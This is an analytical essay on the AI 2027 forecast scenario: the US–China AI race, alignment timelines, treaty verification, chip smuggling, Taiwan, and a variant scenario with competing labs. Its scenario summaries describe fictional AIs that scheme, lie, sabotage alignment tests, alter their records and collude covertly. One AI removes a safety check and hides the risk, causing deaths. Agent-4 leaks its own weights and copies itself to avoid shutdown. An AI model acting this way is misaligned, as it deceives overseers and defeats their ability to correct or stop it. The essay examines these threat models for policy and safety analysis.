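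On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander supports the prediction by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. He thinks a country about to fall behind must either surrender or gamble. But the Soviet Union did neither when the United States was the only nuclear power. It built its own bomb by 1949, and a long standoff followed. The same could happen with AI if the leader held back, or if it ran into diminishing returns and its rival caught up.

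He answers that a superintelligence would be easier to use than a nuclear bomb. A government that would never kill millions of people might still be willing to replace a hostile regime without bloodshed, as happens in China in 2030. Progress is also much faster in the story. The Soviet Union took about four years to catch up on the bomb, but when AIs do the research, a lag of three months might be too long.

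The prediction therefore depends mainly on whether a short lead in AI gives a country a decisive advantage. If it does, a rival that neither fights nor makes a deal has effectively surrendered, almost by definition. Otherwise, the two countries could compete for decades without any of the three outcomes. AI 2027 assumes the advantage is decisive, so its endings aren't evidence that it is.

### Can OpenBrain solve alignment in months?

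The AI Futures Project concedes that the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. OpenBrain goes from the misaligned Safer-1 to the aligned Safer-2 in about a month of rapid experiments. The project defends this pace by arguing that AIs do all the coding and most of the thinking, and that hundreds of top researchers would need many years without AI help. If AIs make research 20 times faster, one month is worth 20 months of ordinary progress, provided that alignment research speeds up as much as other AI research. It may speed up less, because humans have to read and argue about the reports to check AIs they don't fully trust.

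A more serious difficulty comes after Safer-2, when humans can no longer read the models. If Safer-2 is aligned, it can check Safer-3, and Safer-3 can help make Safer-4 safe. But an error at any stage could pass to all later models. If, for illustration, each of the three steps from Safer-1 to Safer-4 had an 80% chance of working, the chance that all three work would be about 51%.

Training Safer-1, the first model in the chain, also carries a risk. According to a note in AI 2027, OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to help train it because research now moves too fast for people to keep up unaided. OpenBrain thinks it can keep Agent-4 under control, but Agent-4 has already tried once to make its successor loyal to it and has good reason to try again.

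However, the slowdown ending would be more plausible, and the racing ending less so, if the first AIs to automate AI research still reasoned mostly in English, which the AI Futures Project accepts is possible. In AI 2027, OpenBrain can't read Agent-4's thoughts because it let its models reason in long lists of numbers. If they reasoned mostly in English, misalignment would be much easier to notice, and OpenBrain might not have to give up so much speed to become safer.

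### Would rival AIs work together?

The secret agreements between American and Chinese AIs are another doubtful step. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 have different goals, run on separate and heavily guarded networks, and have strong reasons to deceive each other. Either could also report the other to the humans.

In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 could communicate with Safer-4 through euphemisms hidden in writing that it publishes. American diplomats tell China that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned, but Chinese leaders suspect a trick, so exposing it achieves little. Consensus-1 removes the need for trust. Alexander suggests on Astral Codex Ten that AIs might also agree to edit their own weights so that they want to keep a treaty, which human negotiators can't do.

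DeepCent-2's cooperation before Consensus-1 is harder to explain. Until enough chips have been replaced, the stronger AI could take what the weaker one offers and then break the deal, just as the United States could. DeepCent-2 might accept this risk because its alternatives are worse, since it has less compute than its rival and its makers would probably shut it down if they discovered its goals.

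The racing ending might not need the agreement between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, because Agent-5 gains the American government's trust before the two AIs make any deal. If they couldn't cooperate, each would still have its own country's weapons and factories, and a war between them could be as dangerous for humans as their alliance. Rivalry would help humans only if they could use one AI to learn the truth about the other, and leaders would have to believe what a rival country's AI told them.

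### How fast could AIs build a robot economy?

Critics have also disputed how quickly AI transforms the physical world in the scenario. One, in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, points to "enormous inertia in the real world" that will delay complete change in society. In eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, the Brussels policy researcher Andrea Castagna objects that nobody can simply add a superintelligent computer to military or government structures that have evolved over decades.

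The defence relies partly on history. During the Second World War, the American government asked Ford to build a bomber factory at Willow Run, and three years later it was producing a bomber every hour. Ford had nearly unlimited money, strong government support and experienced managers. A superintelligence would have the same advantages, and AI 2027 assumes it could do in one year what took wartime officials three. Alexander presents this argument on Astral Codex Ten but admits he is sceptical of it.

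He also thinks that competition with China would overcome political resistance. If full automation made an economy grow by 50% a year and half-hearted automation by 25%, he writes, a delay of more than about a year would be "slow-motion national suicide". If two economies started at the same size, the faster one would be 20% larger after one year and about two and a half times as large after five. The pressure is real, but these figures suggest that a year of caution would do a country less harm than his phrase implies.

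The last stage of the racing ending requires much faster growth than the first. The AI Futures Project says an independent robot economy would double in about a year at the end of 2028, and somewhat faster with trade. If robot production started at a million a month and doubled every year, factories would build about 32 million more robots by mid-2030, far too few to fill large parts of the ocean. Doubling every three months would produce about 270 million, and doubling every month would produce nearly 400 billion.

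The AI Futures Project considers such speeds possible, since some plants and insects double in weeks. But it also says that economic growth in the story speeds up roughly 30 times (about 1.5 orders of magnitude) over a few years. The modern economy doubles about every 20 years, so growing 30 times as fast would mean doubling about every eight months. Robot production growing at that rate would add only some 43 million robots by mid-2030. The robot sector could grow faster than the economy as a whole, and factories and solar panels take up space too, but 2030 still looks early for the world the ending describes.

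A slower robot economy would delay human extinction in the racing ending but might not prevent it. Consensus-1 needs enough machines to run its power plants and chip factories without people, and it is willing to wait for them. The delay would help only if humans discovered its real goals and could still switch it off, but by 2029 it runs on all the replacement chips in both countries. Slow factories would make more difference before the deal, because both countries would have fewer new weapons in 2028 and their governments would have more time to negotiate while humans could still decide the terms.

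## Why human negotiators fail in AI 2027

Human diplomats could have settled the race long before the AIs did. Across the scenario's two endings, China seeks or supports a pause four times between August and December 2027 but never gets one. The last human attempt, a summit in June 2028, ends in an argument about whether anyone can trust China's AI.

### The talks of 2027 and 2028

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, American diplomats consider in August 2027 what an arms control treaty for AI might look like. They ask whether both countries could halt research if someone found evidence of an AI going rogue, and how each would monitor the other. Large datacenters are easy to detect, and the diplomats can use nuclear treaties as a starting point. But the administration would rather extend the American lead on its own, so China's approaches don't lead to an agreement.

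In October, after the leak about Agent-4, China backs the European demand for a pause. Americans have reason to doubt China's motives, because Chinese propaganda bots have spent years trying to turn them against AI. China may sincerely fear AI, but a pause would also stop the United States from extending its lead.

In the racing ending, the General Secretary goes much further in November and offers "unprecedented concessions" for a pause treaty. He knows that advanced AI could let the United States bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. Most of the American public favours talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. AI 2027 doesn't specify the concessions, so it is hard to judge whether a better offer would have worked.

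The slowdown ending has the most serious talks, in December, when OpenBrain has just lost its lead. Diplomats discuss five options:

- do nothing
- go to war
- pause AI development
- merge their research into one international project, on the model of the physics laboratory CERN or the satellite organization Intelsat
- create an international regulator, like the one for nuclear energy, to monitor alignment and dangerous uses

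Both countries have already worked on the technology to enforce an agreement, and their engineers think it would probably work. But neither government wants to appear to be giving in, and neither is convinced that the other couldn't cheat, so they make no agreement. The US then tightens its export controls and requires all chips to carry tamper-resistant devices that track their location, among other things. Similar devices could have helped enforce a treaty, but the US uses these to restrict China.

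At the June 2028 summit, Safer-4 advises the American delegates through earpieces and DeepCent-2 advises the Chinese through laptops. The Americans say that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if China gives them access to the weights. China suspects a trick and refuses. The US then proposes tests that China can run in its own datacenters. Chinese officials have older models build and run them, and the results indicate that DeepCent-2 is aligned. The Americans reply that DeepCent-2, which has been handling security at those datacenters, may have sabotaged the tests, and the talks stall.

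China has no good way to check the warning by then. It would have to hand its most valuable secret to a rival or rely on computers that the suspect AI may control. Exchanging tests would have been easier earlier, when the models were weaker and people could still check the results themselves. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls such technical discussions between the two countries "delicate but doable". It warns that working out how to test for a capability can come close to working out how to build it. It suggests sharing techniques that improve safety much more than capability, such as one that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

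### Why the leader keeps refusing

China asks for a deal because it expects to fall further behind, and the United States refuses because it expects to win. These expectations matter more than who has the better model at the time. In December 2027 the two countries' models are equally capable, but both governments think America's compute will restore its lead.

Even large concessions can fail to secure a treaty. Suppose control over superintelligence is worth 100, and both governments give the United States an 80% chance of winning the race. American leaders see no danger of losing control of their AI, so they value racing at 80. Chinese leaders think there is a 30% chance that the winner's AI will take over, so they value racing at only 14 (20% of 70). They would therefore accept a treaty that removed this danger and gave the United States 86 of the 100. But if American leaders think there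 is a 10% chance that China will cheat and win everything, they value the treaty at only about 77 (90% of 86) and prefer to race.

If American leaders also saw a 30% chance of an AI takeover, racing would be worth 56 to them. They would then prefer the same treaty even if they saw a one-in-three chance that China would cheat. In this example, agreeing on the danger would help a deal more than perfect verification would.

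In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain catches Agent-4 lying in October, so American leaders have seen good evidence of the danger by the December talks. The discovery persuades them to slow down alone for a while, but they still don't want a treaty. They have Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read, and they expect to solve the problem themselves.

### What an earlier deal would have needed

The negotiators' best opportunity was probably in December 2027 of the slowdown ending. DeepCent's leaders already suspect that their own model is misaligned, and OpenBrain could have shown them how it caught Agent-4 by questioning saved versions of it. DeepCent could have done the same with its own model without giving anyone the weights. Both governments would then have had evidence from their own laboratories.

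A pause would also have hurt the United States less than its leaders seem to assume. If either country broke the agreement, OpenBrain could resume with five times DeepCent's compute. Because of that lead, China might have wanted a treaty that limited the number of chips as well as their use, which the United States would have found harder to accept.

The two governments also needed verification equipment that they had already tested. The AI Futures Project says the main problem in December is "not technical but political", but the two overlap, since the governments distrust the equipment partly because nobody has used it to enforce a treaty. If installation took three months, OpenBrain would make more than 12 years of ordinary progress in that time at its September speed. The countries could prevent this by switching off their chips while engineers fitted the devices. That would be very expensive,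 but inspectors could immediately check that the chips were off.

The project's later scenario, AI 2040, has the two countries develop verification technology earlier and reach a deal.

### Four ways to check a promise

To enforce an AI treaty, each country has to know whether the other's declared chips are doing only what the treaty allows, and whether the other has undeclared chips. The AI Futures Project lists four methods.

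| Method | What it could detect | How a country could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence services | Signs of a large training run, found by spies, hackers or satellites | Train the model at a hidden and tightly guarded site |
| Switching chips off | Any declared chip that is still running | Keep undeclared chips running elsewhere |
| Hardware-enabled mechanisms | Forbidden work on a registered chip | Tamper with the device, or never register the chip |
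| AI lie detection | Officials who know about a violation | Keep those officials ignorant, or sabotage the detector |

Intelligence is the easiest method to defeat, and by September 2027 both governments have probably lost their last spies in the other's project.

Switching chips off is the most reliable method because an inspector can easily see whether a datacenter is running. It is also extremely disruptive, since both countries lose AI in business, medicine and everything else that depends on those chips.

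A hardware-enabled mechanism is a device attached to a chip that reports what the chip is doing. Each country would register its advanced chips with the other, which would monitor them for forbidden work, such as training a more capable model. To prevent tampering, the story's AIs propose to enclose the chip and the device in a secure box that checks whether the chip is following the agreed rules. Both countries would help design the devices and supervise their installation, because each would suspect the other of building in a way to bypass them. Inspectors would visit regularly to look for tampering. This would let ordinary uses of AI continue, but it requires the most new technology of the three methods that deal with machines rather than people.

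Lie detection would be the simplest method to use, since each country could ask the other's officials whether they were cheating. Current lie detectors don't work well, though AI research might improve them. Politicians would also resist any device that made it harder for them to lie.

### How a small hidden cluster becomes a threat

Each side will assume that the other has some secret chips. If a country switches off all its declared chips but hides 5% of its former compute, it can still do research roughly 5% as fast as before. If research had been moving at the ordinary human pace, the hidden chips would produce about 18 days of progress in a year, which hardly matters in a short pause.

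A hidden project matters more if AI is already doing the research. In September 2027, AI makes OpenBrain's research 50 times as fast as usual. A hidden project working at 5% of that speed would still move at 2.5 times the ordinary pace, so in four years it would make ten years of progress while an honest rival made none. A long shutdown therefore favours whichever country is better at smuggling chips and finding the other's secret sites.

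Hardware-enabled mechanisms reduce this danger only if the treaty lets research continue in the monitored datacenters. With an AI like Safer-1, those datacenters could do research at 20 times the ordinary speed, so a hidden project running at 2.5 times would fall further behind every month.

A cluster of that size would not be easy to hide. The scenario's figures for August 2027 imply that China has more than eight million H100-equivalents, so 5% would be over 400,000, about five times the capacity of Huawei's real datacenter at Horinger. China could divide the chips among smaller sites, which would be harder to find but harder to use for a single large training run.

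### A proposed treaty to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, is the most detailed recent proposal for a US–China agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, for decades if necessary. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition and each make its own checks, and other countries would have to join too. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the two countries alone would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

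The treaty would limit how much computation a developer could use to train a model:

| Arithmetic operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10^22 | Allowed without either |

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the maximum, and Agent-1 in AI 2027 uses 4,000 times the maximum. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones at that scale.

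The coalition would find existing chips through sales records, power use, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and it would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s running at half their maximum speed would take two to four years to reach the upper limit but only a week or two to pass the lower one, so the rule on chips could not enforce the lower limit by itself.

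The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable, because better algorithms would gradually make any limit on computation ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in less than three years, a cluster with 5% of a country's former compute could do what all of that compute could do at the start. After five years, 16 H100s could do what nearly 3,900 do today. Progress would presumably be slower under a ban, but one discovery can make a large difference. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

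Such a discovery might need few chips, so monitoring datacenters could easily miss it. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and propose relying on intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers to check that those people are not doing it. Article IX of the draft treaty would also place auditors inside some organizations, including ones that used to do AI research. Inspectors would check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had broken the ban.

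Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would give up the American lead, risk exposing sensitive information and create powers that governments could abuse. A country could also leave the treaty and quickly resume training, because the chips would still exist. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI.

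### What is ready and what is not

Governments can already send inspectors into datacenters, count chips, monitor power use and check whether machines are off. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, covers human inspectors and controls on personnel as well as cryptography and special hardware, so a treaty need not depend on a single invention. Scher and colleagues would first give inspectors continuous physical access, then develop tamper-resistant devices. They believe this approach would be enough if governments acted today.

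The devices themselves are not ready. Methods for confirming remotely what a chip is doing are at an early stage, and an owner might defeat them just by refusing to update the chip's software. It is also hard to tell dangerous work from harmless work on the same chips, as Scher acknowledges in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

Researchers disagree about whether governments have to wait for better technology. Sceptics say that countries won't accept monitoring unless it protects their trade secrets and other sensitive information. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that technical problems don't make a slowdown unworkable. Inspectors can do much of what the missing devices would do, but they may see more than a government wants to reveal. This would be a serious obstacle by December 2027 in AI 2027,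 because inspectors would need access to sites that both projects have isolated to keep out spies.

They also disagree about how much hidden chips matter. In their account of Kokotajlo's plan for a slowdown, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI compute is in large datacenters that countries could declare, that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with monitored ones. Scher and colleagues insist on tracking down existing chips because they think neither country would believe the other's declaration. Much of this disagreement comes from the different treaties they have in mind. Kokotajlo's plan lets monitored projects keep advancing, so they can outpace a hidden one, while under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, a hidden project would be the only one making progress.

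Evidence on smuggling supports the more cautious view of declarations. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled chips in China is more than half of its central estimate for all of China's AI compute. China could therefore omit 5% of its chips from a declaration without outsiders detecting it from public data. Inspectors with access to sales and power records should be able to narrow that range, but American officials would have to trust those records too.

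A treaty that slowed AI research without stopping it would also be harder to check than a shutdown. IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that even deliberately paced automated AI research might improve AI much faster than it improves today. Inspectors would then have to measure how fast the research was going, whereas under a shutdown they would only have to check whether the chips were running.

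Nuclear arms control offers some encouragement. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, the policy researcher Tim Fist cites seismic monitoring, which can detect underground explosions and so made a nuclear test ban verifiable. But the United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and neither has ratified it, so it has never entered into force.

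## Taiwan in the scenarios, from threat to invasion

If talks fail, China could still slow the United States down by cutting off its supply of chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the best AI chips, for designers such as Nvidia. China claims Taiwan as part of its territory. In AI 2027, TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips in August 2027, so a war over the island could stop most of the growth in American compute.

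### A threat that China never carries out

The AI Futures Project brings Taiwan into the story four times:

- **Mid-2026.** While China nationalizes its AI research, some Party members discuss a blockade or a full invasion to remove the West's advantage in chips.
- **February 2027.** After the theft of Agent-2, both countries move forces around the island to show that they are serious.
- **August 2027.** New American export controls make China's disadvantage likely to grow, and Chinese hawks call for action against Taiwan.
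- **December 2027, in the slowdown ending.** As China considers war, AI 2027 adds that the Chinese "were prepping to invade Taiwan anyway".

China doesn't attack Taiwan in either ending. The word "anyway" implies that the preparations have causes besides AI, but the story doesn't explain those causes or how an invasion would affect each country's compute.

### A scenario in which China invades

Such a war is the turning point of *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025), a short scenario posted on the forum LessWrong in the same month as AI 2027. Yitz keeps OpenBrain, DeepCent and most of AI 2027's technical assumptions but changes the politics.

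In 2025 a global trade war turns into a depression. Investors pull out of AI, most AI companies close or nearly close, and OpenBrain only quadruples its compute. By early 2026 the United States gets few chips from Taiwan, and OpenBrain reuses old ones because no competitor is about to overtake it. China has mostly older or smuggled chips, too few to keep up even with OpenBrain's slow growth. China's leaders had always planned to take Taiwan, and the shortage persuades them to do it a year or two earlier than planned.

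In one scenario, China invades Taiwan in late 2026. The United States makes threats but stays out, partly because many American politicians care little about Taiwan now that it sells them so few chips. The invasion is quick and mostly successful, but TSMC's engineers wreck the company's factory before China can take it. The United States and China both start building replacements, which are projected to take more than four years at best.

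In the United States, where the public has turned against AI, the president limits the share of chips that OpenBrain can use for itself. The company still has the world's largest cluster, but can't train a model more than about ten times larger than its current ones. China sets no such limit and pools its chips. DeepCent uses most of its servers for over 90 days to train A1, a model somewhat better than its best human researcher. China also steals almost every important American model and method, which is easy in this story.

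These advantages put China ahead for the first time, but A1 only triples the speed of research. Its copies think so much alike that thousands of them contribute about as much as ten very fast colleagues. DeepCent's researchers believe they could make AI about a hundred times more efficient, but by the end of 2027 costs are only halving each year. At that rate, a hundredfold gain would take six to seven years.

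The story ends there, with a new "AI winter" on the way. China has released A1 to help its economy, and the depression is ending. AI safety activists hope to persuade two world leaders to limit new fabs until someone solves alignment. Yitz calls the story optimistic because superhuman AI does not arrive by the end of the decade, which leaves time for a treaty. Calling it optimistic is partly a joke, since Yitz also describes the story as "in many ways quite horrific" and does not think it is the most likely future.

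China's motive is weaker here than in AI 2027. The United States has already stopped buying most of Taiwan's chips, so it has little to lose if the fabs are destroyed. China gains only by capturing a working fab, and its leaders ought to expect someone to destroy it first.

A treaty is also doubtful, because both governments are building fabs as fast as they can and the story gives them no reason to stop. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an undated forum post, predicts that a war would make cooperation harder. If leaders came to believe during the fighting that AI was decisive, they would probably start secret state projects and attack fabs and datacenters, and there would be little room for safety research.

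### What readers disputed

In the comments on Yitz's post, Kokotajlo called the outcome plausible but complained that the story "ends too soon". He thought it was the best of the few entries for the AI Futures Project's prize, but it fell short because it did not say when AGI would arrive after 2027 or what would follow. This gap is serious because the race could resume when the new fabs opened around 2031, so the delay would help only if people used it to solve alignment or reach an agreement.

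Another reader, mishka, questioned whether copies of one model would think so much alike. If they didn't, thousands of copies of A1 could speed up research far more than threefold, and the existing chips might be enough to reach superhuman AI. The delay therefore depends on the copies thinking alike as well as on the chip shortage.

Vladimir Nesov thought progress might slow without a war. If AI agents were not reliable enough to automate research by about 2027, spending on a single training system would stall at around $100 billion. Chinese companies would then have between a tenth and a hundredth of the American training compute.

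StanislavKrym argued that losing Taiwan could make the race more dangerous, because both countries might reach similarly misaligned models by 2030 with neither far enough ahead to slow down. He supported this partly with chip production figures from ChatGPT, which deserve little weight. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a post about a wider war that includes Taiwan, made a similar argument and asked Kokotajlo's team to redo its compute forecast for a future in which China cuts off Taiwan's chips and has about as much compute as the United States. OpenBrain would then have no lead to use for safety work.

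### How long an American lead would last

Destroying the fabs would not bring about that equality by itself, because existing chips would keep running and the US has most of them.

Suppose TSMC stops supplying chips in August 2027 in AI 2027's story, when American companies have 70% of the world's compute and China has 10%. If the world's total is then 100 units, China is 60 units behind the American companies. In the year to mid-2026, Huawei made about 3% as much compute as the whole world had at the time, so assume China can make 3 units a year by itself. The United States gets less than 20% of its AI chips from companies other than TSMC. At the rate American compute grows in the story, these companies could supply up to about 8 units a year, unless the war stopped them too.

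| China makes | The United States makes | When China catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Never |
| 3 units every year | Nothing | After 20 years |
| 3 units in the first year, doubling every year | Nothing | After 4.3 years |
| 3 units in the first year, doubling every year | 8 units every year | After 5.1 years |
| 3 units every year | 8 units every year | Never, and the gap grows |

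Chips also fail or become too expensive to run, which helps the country that can still replace them. If both countries lost a fifth of their stock every year and only China could make more, China would close the gap by making 3 units a year for about seven years, instead of 20.

Comparing whole countries makes the American position look stronger than it is, because DeepCent has nearly all of China's chips while OpenBrain has only 20 of the 70 American units. DeepCent would match OpenBrain in a little over three years if production stayed steady, or just over two if it doubled every year. The president could respond by giving OpenBrain other companies' compute, as he does in the slowdown ending. That would raise OpenBrain's total to 50 units, and DeepCent would then need about 13 years with steady production or just under four with yearly doubling.

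Even the shortest of these periods is much longer than the four months between the hawks' call for action and the arrival of superintelligence in the racing ending. After an attack in August, DeepCent would still do research at about half OpenBrain's pace. China would also lose its own chip imports, since smuggled and legally imported chips made up nearly half of what it added in the year to mid-2026. An attack on Taiwan would therefore do little to ease the fear of continuing to fall behind that might drive China to strike early.

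An invasion in mid-2026 would have had a much larger effect. Based on the story's figures, the world's AI compute grows from about 25 million H100-equivalents at that time to more than 80 million in August 2027, so about two-thirds of the chips available in the later stages of the race don't exist yet when Party members first discuss an invasion. Without those chips, both countries would develop AI more slowly, which would give China more time but not put it ahead.

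The amount of time depends on how long it takes to replace TSMC, and estimates vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a report that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a prediction that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. If Chinese output doubled every year and the United States made nothing, China would have 17 units after 20 months and 55 after four years, compared with 70 for the United States. The rebuilding period in Yitz's story is therefore long enough to threaten the American lead only if China expands production very quickly.

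### Chip production outside Taiwan

Current forecasts don't support such fast growth. In Epoch AI's forecast, Huawei's output could fall from about 4% of Nvidia's to 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips, which a war could well cut off. If Nvidia's output doubled each year between 2026 and 2028, that fall would mean Huawei's output didn't grow at all, as in the table's 20-year case. Zero growth is probably too low an estimate for wartime, because a government that had lost its imports would put more money into its own fabs.

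The United States would still have TSMC's plant in Arizona and whatever Intel could make. AI 2027's figure of more than 80% is for TSMC as a company, so it may include chips made in Arizona. If it does, the United States depends somewhat less on the island itself than the figure implies. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that the United States might keep much of its lead, because it would stop selling chips to China and crack down harder on smuggling. The post describes this as uncertain and calls for a proper model of how quickly each country could expand production.

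Either country could also attack the other's fabs. China might disable American ones with cyberattacks, and the United States might retaliate in kind or bomb Chinese ones. If neither country could make chips, the United States would again have the advantage of a larger stock.

China would find it hard to benefit even from fabs it captured intact. Much of TSMC's advantage comes from the skill of its engineers and from knowledge that only a few people have, and these engineers and experts would have little wish to help an occupying power.

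China might do better with pressure short of an invasion. It could blockade Taiwan or seize some outlying islands, then offer to stop in return for chips. The United States might agree to loosen export controls, or to share technology from TSMC or ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. American leaders who didn't expect superintelligence might not see this as a large concession. In AI 2027, Party members mention a blockade in mid-2026, but China never tries to bargain with one.

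### How likely an invasion is

Yitz's date has arrived, and China had not invaded Taiwan by the start of October 2026. That month, The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reported that American officials thought an invasion before 2028 unlikely. They pointed to delays in China's military preparations, which anti-corruption campaigns had disrupted. They also thought China was waiting for Taiwan's 2028 election in the hope of a more favourable government, and might consider force if the pro-independence Democratic Progressive Party won again.

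The year 2027 became prominent because of a 2021 warning by Admiral Philip Davidson, then the American commander in the region. Accounts differ on what he meant. According to Yang (2026), in *The US is re-evaluating the threat of Chinese military action in Taiwan*, he said that China wanted to be ready to invade within six years. Fox News' *US intel softens on China threat, says no Taiwan invasion planned* reports that he said China could try to take the island in that time.

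The difference between being ready to attack and planning to attack also explains how two American judgments can both be true. In late 2025 the Pentagon said that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027. In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies concluded that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027", as Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) reports. They also found that China had no fixed timeline and that its officials recognized a high risk of failure. The second judgment is less durable because leaders can change their plans much faster than they can build an invasion force, an objection that Brent Sadler, a retired navy captain at the Heritage Foundation, made to Fox News.

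*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites forecasts from the prediction market Manifold that gave a 22% chance of China invading Taiwan by the end of 2027 and a 37% chance before 2030, not counting blockades. The post's author thought 22% a bit high and bet accordingly. The two figures imply that if China had not invaded by the end of 2027, the chance of an invasion in the next two years would be about 19%.

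None of this suggests that a shortage of AI chips would be the main cause of a war. According to Yang, the factors the intelligence agencies cited included the readiness of China's forces, politics in Taiwan and whether the United States would intervene. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war could start for such reasons before either government takes superintelligence seriously, and it criticizes AI forecasters for leaving out this possibility. How much the omission matters depends on how fast AI advances. Both endings of AI 2027 reach superintelligence by April 2028, so a war after Taiwan's next election might come too late to change who reaches it first. If superintelligence does not arrive until the 2030s, as some of the forecasters behind AI 2027 now expect, most of the chips needed for it have not been made yet, and a war in 2028 or 2029 could delay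 it by years.

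## A scenario with three American companies close together

Yitz's story changes the chip supply but keeps OpenBrain as the only American company that matters. Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* gives OpenBrain two strong competitors. Veld wrote the scenario in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and the AI Futures Project published it on its blog in January 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped him choose the events and broadly agree that they are at least plausible.

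Veld made two main changes to AI 2027:

- **A closer race.** At the start of 2027, two other American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only one month behind OpenBrain. Veld chose this because several real companies seemed close to the lead when he was writing.
- **An AI that resists shutdown.** Agent-4 is still misaligned, but it prepares for the possibility that OpenBrain will find out. Kokotajlo admits it was a flaw in AI 2027's slowdown ending that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies".

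Veld kept AI 2027's dates to see what these changes did. He also made alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent, and AIs better at manipulating people. The ending depends on these smaller changes too, so comparing the two scenarios doesn't isolate the effect of a closer race.

### Three companies, four models

DeepCent is more than six months behind until China steals Agent-2, which becomes the basis of DeepCent's own model, Deep-1. OpenBrain then builds Agent-3, which reasons in numbers that people can't read, and NeuroMorph soon uses the same method in Neuro-2. Elaris Labs tries it too but finds that it makes bad behaviour harder to catch. Elaris sells its models on their reliability, so it keeps them reasoning in text.

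In May and June 2027, competition for customers and investors pushes the companies to release AI that can do much of the remote work people do, and unemployment jumps. A hospital network uses Neuro-2 to update the software that dispenses its medicines. Neuro-2 removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four intensive care patients die of overdoses. Its records show that it had identified the risk and didn't tell the engineers. Its training had rewarded speed, and it wasn't trying to harm anyone.

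The deaths turn anger about jobs into protests. Congress requires AI companies to give their model weights to the Department of Energy for security tests and provides $1.5 billion for safety research. NeuroMorph more than doubles its own safety work and gets better at detecting deception inside its models. Elaris uses that research to train Elara-3, which reasons in numbers without the bad behaviour seen in Elaris's earlier experiments.

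| Company | Model in August 2027 | Compute spent on safety | The model's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | Agent-3 | 3% | Misaligned, but it mostly follows instructions |
| NeuroMorph | Neuro-3 | 9%, up from 4% | Uncertain after new alignment training |
| Elaris Labs | Elara-3 | 7% | Mostly those its developers intended |
| DeepCent | Deep-1 | Not stated | Misaligned, but it mostly follows instructions |

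More companies at the frontier mean a wider variety of powerful AIs. If each of three companies had an independent 30% chance of aligning its model, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 66%, and the chance that at least one failed would be 97%. Real companies' chances are not independent, because the companies use similar methods and learn from one another, as Elaris does from NeuroMorph. But Veld makes the same general point, that a close race makes both aligned and misaligned AIs more likely.

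### Agent-4 avoids a final shutdown

OpenBrain finishes Agent-4 in September, and Agent-4 schemes against the company as in AI 2027. It is also very good at prediction and foresees that OpenBrain may soon discover its goals. If it escaped alone, it would have few chips, no powerful allies and no excuse if someone caught it, so it uses its role in OpenBrain's cybersecurity to let Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights. OpenBrain doesn't notice the theft, and the hackers don't know they had help.

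Deep-1 already runs most of DeepCent's research. Its human supervisors tell it to study Agent-4 cautiously, but Deep-1 secretly allies with it. Hundreds of thousands of copies of the two models begin working together, and Deep-1 improves so quickly that DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

On October 10, a whistleblower leaks the evidence against Agent-4. NeuroMorph and Elaris, already in merger talks, combine under the Elaris name with Elara-3 as their main model. The president orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other's alignment under the Department of Energy's supervision. In a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to design. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is scheming, but human experts find the results ambiguous. Agent-4 is more capable, has altered its own records, and draws attention to anything suspicious that Elara-3 has done.

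The White House decides that it can't keep running an AI that is "more likely than not to be misaligned" and has OpenBrain shut Agent-4 down. Elara-3 stays in use under strict controls. In China, Deep-2 encourages experts to believe that the Americans rejected Agent-4 because it would not serve their plans for dominance. DeepCent still worries about sabotage and stops running Agent-4, but only after Agent-4 has copied itself to computers elsewhere.

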